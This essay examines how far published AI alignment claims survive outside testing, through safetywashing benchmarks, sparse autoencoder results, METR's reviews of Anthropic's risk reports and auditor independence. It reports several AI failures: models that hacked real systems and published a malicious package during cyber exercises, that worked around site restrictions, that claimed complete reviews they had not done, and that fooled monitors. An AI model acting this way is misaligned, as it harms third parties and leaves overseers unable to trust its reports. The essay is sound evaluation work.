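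Some recent announcements are much more careful than VIPER's. In February 2025 the British chip organisation lowRISC announced a proof about CHERIoT-Ibex, a processor core that Microsoft created. According to Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox*, the proof shows that the design performs the same memory operations as the specification for any stream of instructions. The announcement, *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, has a boastful title but warns against relying on any single technique. Engineers who read it learn what the proof covers and that they must test the rest.

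### Proposals for AI with proved safety properties

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that a developer supply each system with a mathematical model of the part of the world it affects, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a limit on the probability that it will not. Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to develop the tools, though he bases his lower estimate of extinction risk on what models have learned from human writing, not on any such proof.

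Formal verification is attractive even when an AI system has scored zero on a blackmail test, because a proof would cover every situation in the world model, including those nobody thought to test and those in which the system suspects it is being tested.

The difficulty lies in the same connections that VIPER's designers could not prove. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees about real events. Supporters can answer that a world model need not be complete, because it can include uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft. That answer is convincing for a narrow job such as controlling a machine whose behaviour engineers have measured for years. It is much weaker for a general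 assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how people respond to what they read.

Writing the specification may be even harder. To prove that an assistant never blackmails anyone, someone would have to define blackmail precisely enough for a computer to recognise it in any conversation, even when the threat is a polite hint. Proving that the software around the assistant never sends a message outside the company would be far easier. A developer could truthfully announce that proof even if the assistant could still blackmail people inside the company.

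## How alignment claims have fared under outside testing

Nobody has proved that a general AI assistant is aligned, so claims about alignment techniques depend on tests. The most informative tests come from people who had no part in making the claim. In October 2025, for example, researchers reported the results of stronger tests on 12 published defences against the manipulation of AI models. Many of the defences had been announced with failure rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time under the stronger tests.

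No one has established what share of all alignment claims survive outside testing, and the known cases are not a fair sample. Testers tend to choose methods that are famous, easy to obtain or already under suspicion, which makes alignment claims look less reliable than they are. Two other biases have the opposite effect: companies decide which outsiders may test their models, and researchers often leave failures unpublished.

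Navaie's pilot study comes closest to a systematic count. Of the ten alignment papers it covered, none cited independent verification and nine discussed their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0% to 27.8% for verification and 59.6% to 98.2% for limitations.

Navaie argues that even the upper limit of 27.8% shows that independent verification is uncommon, but this is true only if the ten papers are typical. The measure is also harsh, because a paper that introduces a method usually appears before anyone else can test it. A fairer study would return to each claim two or three years later and look for outside tests. The pilot is more informative about worst-case results. All four papers on robustness or deliberately provoking failures reported them, but none of the six on human feedback or the inner workings of models did.

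In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles of good practice. The papers included OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's original paper on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with written principles. All eight scored 0 on full reporting, which covers failed experiments and conflicts of interest. Readers could therefore hardly tell how many unsuccessful versions came before the published one. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed with 83% of the 24 scores. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79. Navaie chose the papers as illustrations, so the scores can't be used to estimate a rate for the field either.

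The audit is inconsistent about independent verification. According to its text, scores were near zero in every group of papers, but its table gives averages of 0.75 for human feedback, 0 for provoking failures, and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. Some papers may have earned partial credit for releasing the materials others need to repeat the work, which this principle also covers. If so, they made outside checks possible, which is useful, but the scores don't show that anyone carried out those checks.

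### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A model can do better on a safety test even if the alignment technique did nothing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether common safety benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capability score.

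Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

Scores on two popular alignment benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public choose between two anonymous models' answers. Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other about as strongly, at 67.5% on average. The two alignment benchmarks also correlated with the amount of computing used in training, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A developer could therefore raise its alignment score by training a bigger model and then present the gain as safety research,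 which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The gain can be real even when the correlation is high, since a more capable model may be better at following instructions. Both benchmarks measure which answers people or a grading model prefer, and neither would reveal whether a model is willing to blackmail someone. The models in the study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now several generations old, and no direct reply appears to have repeated the analysis on current ones.

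The Windows on Theory blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models are more aligned on several measures. It treats this as good news, but not good enough for the higher stakes of more capable systems. The graphs are sketches of the writer's intuitions, so they cannot show whether the measures reflect alignment or ability.

A developer can measure how much a technique contributes by testing the same model with and without it. Suppose an old model scores 70 on an honesty test, and a new model trained with the technique scores 90. If the new model scores 87 when trained without it, the technique contributed only 3 points. Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4 can isolate the effect of a training change because they changed the training of a single model, whereas Leike's comparison of Claude models from May and November 2025 combines the effects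 of many differences between the models.

### The case of sparse autoencoders

Some researchers have tested their own favourite method and reported that it fell short. The best example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large catalogue. Researchers hoped that each latent would match a concept people could recognise, such as deception, so that developers could look for dangerous intentions directly instead of inferring them from a model's answers.

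In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study the basic science behind them. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) described sparse autoencoders as "an effective technique" for finding interpretable features. This claim was about research, not readiness for deployment, but it helped justify the large amount of time researchers spent on the method.

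In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a progress update on whether the method was useful in practice. Seven of the eight authors had also written the 2024 paper. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that contained jailbreaks, which are text designed to defeat a model's safety training. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, some with types of jailbreak that the detectors had not seen.

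The competing method was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single latent could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 latents did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

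The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, which had helped the team discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the test, which may have stopped the linear probes from relying on formatting. The task may also have suited autoencoders badly, because a model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. Smith and colleagues took these possibilities seriously but still gave the research lower priority, and they suspected that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it.

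Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match autoencoders on practical tasks. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they described their results as "now substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. Two of the five authors had also worked on the DeepMind update, so the two studies are not fully independent.

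The preprint of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether the method helped with practical tasks. A success rate estimated from the papers published by then would have made the method look much better than it later proved to be.

More failures have appeared since. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test with known correct features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real models may differ from this test, but the result comes from a separate team. The method still has uses, and Smith and colleagues recommend it for finding faults in datasets and exploring behaviour that nobody can yet explain.

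The DeepMind researchers had put their time and reputations into sparse autoencoders, so their report is good evidence that people sometimes publish against their own interest. But they could do so without much harm to themselves, because they worked for a rich company with other projects and also had a positive result to publish, that linear probes monitor models effectively and with little compute. The founder of a startup whose only product was a sparse autoencoder would have found the same report much harder to write.

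### The optimism of January 2026, ten months later

There is already a good deal of later evidence to compare with Leike's recent *Alignment is not solved*. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by Ryan Greenblatt, reported that on long, difficult tasks Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, or cheated without making it clear. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved repeating a published study, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

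Greenblatt had expected better of these models because of how Anthropic described them. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual way of using them, and part to Anthropic fitting them too closely to its own measurements and in-house experience. He thinks commercial incentives or other biases might explain the rest. His account is one user's experience and gives no failure rate. He also has an interest, since Redwood depends on donors who fund work on unsolved safety problems. But he gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, which counts against the idea that he was trying to keep donors alarmed.

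More serious cases followed. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Another incident took place in January, the month of Leike's post, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

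In September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed everything was a simulation. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It also admitted that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

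The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of the institute's 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the figure does not measure how often customers would see such behaviour.

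Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

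Leike's narrowest claim was that agentic misalignment fell to "essentially 0". If he meant the blackmail and sabotage tests, neither Greenblatt's assessment nor the October report contradicts it. Overselling unfinished work is a different fault from blackmail or sabotage, and even in the hacking incidents, the models were still trying to complete the exercises they had been given.

The claim is less secure if he meant agentic misalignment in general. In later case studies, Anthropic also applies the term to a model that protects another model or steers a human colleague against a user's instructions. Any such case in a newer Claude model would contradict his statement that the rate has stayed near zero since. A judge could have resolved this ambiguity by asking in January which scenarios the rate covered.

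Leike's broader judgement, that there was solid evidence developers could manage these problems as reinforcement learning grew, now looks weaker. He had based much of his optimism on automated auditing, although he called such audits "very imperfect", and audits before release failed to reveal how reckless Mythos 5 could be. Some evidence does support him. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

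### When AI agents write the report

AI models now write some of the reports behind alignment claims. By January, Claude was doing most of the transcript reading for Leike's team. If a model misreports its own work, a false statement can end up in an announcement even if no researcher exaggerated.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents overclaim in a simple setting. They gave 12 models review jobs such as checking a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing program. Eleven models did each of five jobs 20 times, while the twelfth refused three of the jobs. Every model could take in all the files for a job at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

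In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

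Reviewing files is much simpler than writing a research paper, so the rate for research could be higher or lower. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into categories and may have made some errors, but the researchers counted the opened files directly from the agents' logs. They did not try to establish whether any agent intended to deceive.

Greenblatt suspects that such behaviour comes from training that rewards work for looking successful when graders cannot easily check it. That training creates pressure similar to what a researcher with a deadline faces, but it does not involve anyone's career.

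Having a second model check the first is only a partial remedy. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading account even after he told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anyone judging a claim that depends on work by AI agents should ask for the logs and have a person compare a sample of them with the report.

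### Incentive bias or difficult measurement

Most of these failures could have happened to honest researchers with nothing to gain. Anthropic's auditors missed the recklessness of Mythos 5 at least partly because they had never run an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. An academic with no stake in the result could easily have left out the same test. The benchmarks that Ren and colleagues criticised would mislead researchers at a charity as easily as those at a company.

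Outside tests often make a method look worse, but this can happen even if nobody misreports anything. Suppose ten teams have methods that each remove 40% of some misbehaviour, and chance makes their measured results range from 20% to 60%. If only the teams that measured more than 50% announce their results, every announced result will be too high, and careful outside tests will usually find smaller effects. Incentives may still affect which teams announce, but the lower outside results alone cannot show that they do.

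Two pieces of evidence point weakly towards incentive bias. One is the part of the gap that Greenblatt could not explain, though he mentions commercial incentives only as a possibility. The other is Anthropic's explanation in July, which was more favorable to its models than the evidence justified. But the company attributes this to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and it corrected the explanation about ten weeks before its stock-market listing, when a reassuring story would have been especially valuable. Anthropic had also disclosed in an April risk report that Claude Mythos Preview was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

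To separate bias from the difficulty of measurement, a researcher could give the same transcripts and test scores to 30 employees who own shares in the company and 30 outside specialists, and ask each to write a one-paragraph summary. Readers who did not know who wrote each summary would then rate how safe it made the model sound. If the employees' summaries were consistently more reassuring, shares or loyalty to the company would be a likely cause. If both groups were equally reassuring and later tests proved them wrong, the problem would mainly be the evidence they were given. An outside team could start with the full Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has published.

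## Choosing reviewers who do not depend on the claimant

An outside test helps someone judge a claim only if the tester would have reported a failure. A review is independent if the reviewers' pay, access and careers do not depend on the result. Few reviews of AI companies fully meet that standard, so anyone relying on one usually has to work out how far it falls short and how much to discount it.

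### What a pass is worth

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 readiness claims, of which 270 (27%) are true. A reviewer tests them all and passes 243 of the true claims (90%) and 73 of the 730 false ones (10%). Of the 316 claims that pass, 243 are true, so a pass raises the chance that a claim is true from 27% to about 77%.

Now suppose the reviewer hopes the claimants will hire her again and gives them the benefit of every doubt, so that half of the false claims pass. Then 608 claims pass, of which 243 are true, so a pass raises the chance that a claim is true only to about 40%. If she let through 90% of the false claims, the funder would learn nothing from a pass.

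A reviewer's leniency reduces the value of a failed test much less than that of a passed one. A failed test lowers the chance that a claim is true to about 4% with the strict reviewer and about 7% with the lenient one. A judge can therefore take a friendly reviewer's criticism almost at face value while heavily discounting her approval.

Reviewers need to be well informed as well as independent. A reviewer with no ties to the company may pass half of the false claims because she saw only a summary of the evidence. A reviewer who is friendlier to the company but has full access might pass only a fifth of them, and her approval would then raise the chance that the claim is true to about 62%. Since the company normally decides who gets access, someone judging the claim may have to choose between an independent reviewer and a well-informed one.

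When a strict reviewer passes a claim, the chance that it is true is 77%. If a second strict reviewer also passes it, and the two make unrelated mistakes, the chance rises to about 97%. If they use the same tests and miss the same faults, the chance stays at 77%.

### Six forms of dependence

| What the reviewer depends on | How it can soften a verdict | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company can take its business elsewhere | Who pays, and whether both sides agreed the fee before the test |
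| Access | The company can withdraw models, data or interviews | Whether a contract guarantees access for a fixed period, whatever the findings |
| Selection | The company can pick someone likely to agree | Who made the choice, and whom they turned down |
| Control over publication | The company can block or cut the review | The contract's terms on vetoes, and a public statement of every cut |
| Future jobs | The reviewer may hope to work for the company | Where earlier reviewers went, and whether they had to wait before moving |
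| Shared funders | Donors who own shares may dislike bad news | The main donors and their holdings in AI companies |

Payment is the easiest of these dependencies to trace. Shared funders are easy to miss because the money may pass through a charity such as Coefficient Giving, whose main donors personally held Anthropic shares until 2025. Hopes of a future job leave no record, and the field is so small that nearly every reviewer could plausibly end up working for a company she has reviewed.

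Readers can check for several forms of dependence at once by asking whether the reviewer has ever published an unfavourable verdict on the company making the claim and, if so, whether the company let her review its work again.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such arrangements change what reviewers report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of the required measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

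*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

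To test the old system, the researchers had the same colleges repeat readings at some of the other plants without warning the auditors. The colleges found about 56% of those readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% within them. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limits. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors. Research on alignment claims still lacks a comparison of this kind.

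If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, they passed about 65% of the dirty readings under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. Under the same assumption, a passing report was correct about 66% of the time under the old rules and 92% under the new ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average and mostly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator acted on bad readings. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off. An AI company that gets a bad review rarely faces a comparable penalty, so more honest reviews might improve what people know about its models without leading the company to change them.

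Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also warn that the result may not apply to other industries.

Claims about alignment are harder to recheck than pollution readings. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a week later, but AI companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Repeat checks would work for a narrow claim, such as a failure rate on stated scenarios. AI companies could pay into a common fund, a regulator could choose the evaluator by lot, and another team could rerun a fifth of the tests.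 The lottery would give less protection than it did in Gujarat if only a handful of organisations had the skills to take part.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety arguments. It has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. These reviews show what an outside reviewer can find and how much that depends on the terms of the review.

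In October 2025, Anthropic claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the assessment as practice for possible future obligations. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft internal review, sample test data and answers to further questions. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests could miss a model that pursued a bad aim without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

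The most useful discovery came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. There is no sign that anyone was dishonest, but nobody outside the company could have found the error by reading the public version.

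METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's.

Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR found before publication. METR's draft review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. Someone who read only the final review would have thought the original argument was stronger than it was. For its next review, METR published its assessments of both the original and the revised report and recommended that readers use the assessment of the original.

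Anthropic made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6. It gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but called several of the supporting claims weak. It was unsure whether Anthropic's tests would reveal bad goals that Opus 4.6 tried to hide, partly because models can often tell that a test scenario is artificial. METR said its overall confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones.

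Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, though it did not know how Anthropic had conducted it. The five may instead have misunderstood the question at first. Still, this is a rare documented case of employees' judgements moving towards the answer that supported their employer's argument. A fair follow-up also has to question the employees whose original answers supported that argument.

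In May 2026, METR reviewed the next claim, that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development in any field. METR had more non-public material, including some left over from the previous review. This time it found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of METR's own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR repeated its verdict in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

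Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, partly because severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". For this review, METR saw only the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public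 evidence suggested. After hearing from Anthropic, they changed some wording and details but none of their conclusions.

The August report also has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model's comments may help find errors, but a company cannot count a model it trains as an independent reviewer.

In its overall verdicts, METR agreed with Anthropic four times, but none of those agreements shows that an alignment technique is ready. By October, METR was relying mostly on what the models could not do, and that reassurance will end as the models improve. METR's criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement because it published them under terms that gave Anthropic considerable control.

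### More access, less public evidence

Until October 2026, Anthropic could remove secrets from METR's work and, in March and again in October, could also veto the whole review. It never used the veto, and the only redaction in March reworded one minor point. But a veto can influence a reviewer even if it is never used, and readers might not learn about a review that a company had blocked.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *Anthropic Gives Six at METR Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026).

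On 5 November, METR published two reviews based on wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this finding, although it was unwelcome for a company two weeks from its stock-market listing.

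The other review shows a drawback of closer access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But without the removed evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement more than before, just as it is working more closely with the company.

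### Who chose METR, and who pays it

Anthropic chose METR to review its reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, although a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to refuse the audit.

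Gyges is right about the formal power, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties. The reviews are evidence against the idea that METR approves whatever it receives. However, METR has always agreed that the risk was low, so nobody knows what either side would do if METR concluded that a model already earning billions of dollars was too dangerous to keep running.

Donors fund METR, which acknowledges their support in a June 2026 progress report. In 2024 it announced about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from wealthy philanthropists. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits, in which the plant paid the auditor. A judge should still ask for a current list of large donors, since Anthropic's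 stock market listing may lead some of its shareholders to fund AI safety groups.

Reviewing several companies at once can make an evaluator less dependent on any of them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR led a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one company withdrew from such an exercise while the others stayed, outsiders would notice and could ask why.

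### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

An evaluator with good access still depends on employees to point out what the documents leave out. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

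The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders do not have the evidence to decide between these accounts. A company has to protect some secrets even from a trusted evaluator, and an employee can break a sensible rule while doing useful safety work. But other employees can become more cautious without knowing who was right. Someone who has noticed a flaw in a safety test may now wonder whether she could lose her job and any unvested shares for mentioning it to an evaluator.

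A judge can ask the company for its written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, and ask the evaluator how many employees it interviewed without a manager present and who chose them. If the company chose every interviewee, the interviews add little to its own account. It would be better for the evaluator to draw names at random from the teams that built and tested the technique, and for the company to promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering the evaluator's questions.

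## Criteria for readiness and a worked example

Even a reviewer with no ties to a company needs a rule for deciding whether a technique passes. Without one, the reviewer and the company can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the technique is good enough. Engineers have used readiness scales for decades, and researchers have recently written several for AI. Each has useful parts, but none is enough by itself to decide whether people can rely on an alignment technique.

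### Readiness scales

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* describes the best-known scale, which has nine levels. A technology is at level 1 when researchers have reported its basic principles, at level 4 when a rough version works in a laboratory, and at level 7 when a prototype works in the environment where people will use it. At level 8 the finished product has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has flown on a successful mission. Each level has an exit criterion, which is the evidence a team must document before moving up. An alignment technique that has worked only in simulated conversations would be at about level 5, however its inventors describe it.

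This scale suits machines whose behaviour engineers can calculate. From level 3 to level 8, the exit criterion is mostly that test results agree with analytical predictions. An engineer can predict how far a strut will bend before loading it, but alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how often a model will lie, so they have few predictions to compare their test results with. The levels also set no limit on how often a system may fail. A chatbot with a million satisfied users could reach level 9 and still do something terrible once in every ten million conversations.

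*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale for software that learns from data. In its version, a system is only as ready as its least ready part, so adding an untested safety filter to a mature product lowers the whole product's level. Any change to part of a deployed system sends the system back to level 7, where engineers test how the parts work together, or to an earlier level. Companies replace models every few months, so under this rule an alignment technique would need new tests several times a year.

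Most of the reviewers in this scheme are insiders. The head of the research team reviews level 0 alone, team members review level 1, and colleagues from engineering join at level 3. The panel that meets before launch represents everyone with a stake in the product, but the level descriptions do not require any of its members to be independent. Such reviews can catch honest mistakes, but they give little protection if the whole company wants to launch.

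*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes five extra gates for military AI, because a system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The system must act within its commanders' intentions (alignment), and tests must give good reason to trust it (justified confidence). Someone must oversee it after launch (governance), its data must match the conditions of use (data readiness), and its operators must know when to doubt it (human readiness). Human readiness is a valuable addition because a warning system doesn't help if staff ignore the warnings.

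Browne and Bailey don't set exact thresholds for passing. They suggest that a system might pass the alignment gate if extensive testing finds no violations of certain constraints, but they don't say how many tests count as extensive. They admit that governance checks can turn into box-checking. They would also let leaders deploy a system that only partly meets a criterion if the need is urgent and everyone knows about the shortfall. That may be right in a war, but a company can also persuade itself that its need is urgent when a rival is about to release a model.

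Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged Lavin's scale with two others and built a panel of language models that assigns a level from a written description. They cite case studies in which products at NASA's level 9 scored as low as level 1 on an AI readiness scale. Their most useful rule is to judge a technique across the full range of uses its promoter claims. If a company has tested a lie detector only on coding reports but sells it for every kind of conversation, the detector is rated on the evidence that it works in all of them, so its level is probably low.

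But Vasquez and colleagues lower the level only when there is explicit evidence of a gap, so an author can get a higher level by leaving a problem out. Navaie gives the lower score when evidence is missing or ambiguous. This rule is better for readiness claims because whoever makes the claim usually decides what to disclose.

### Scoring the evidence behind a claim

Navaie's eight principles cover openness about methods and data, full reporting, claims no stronger than their evidence, independent verification, lasting storage of the research materials, attempts to break the method, an account of what remains uncertain, and guidance on which decisions the result can support. A paper scores 0 on a principle if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if it meets a stated threshold. To score 2 for full reporting, for example, researchers must report failures alongside successes, choose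 their main measures in advance, name their funders and conflicts of interest, and give readers a public way to correct errors. They must also disclose any access to models or computing power that an outsider would lack. A promise that data are "available on request" earns no credit unless the authors explain how to get them.

The requirements grow with the stakes. Exploratory work needs little more than clearly labeled conjectures, while a claim used to justify deployment should meet all eight principles.

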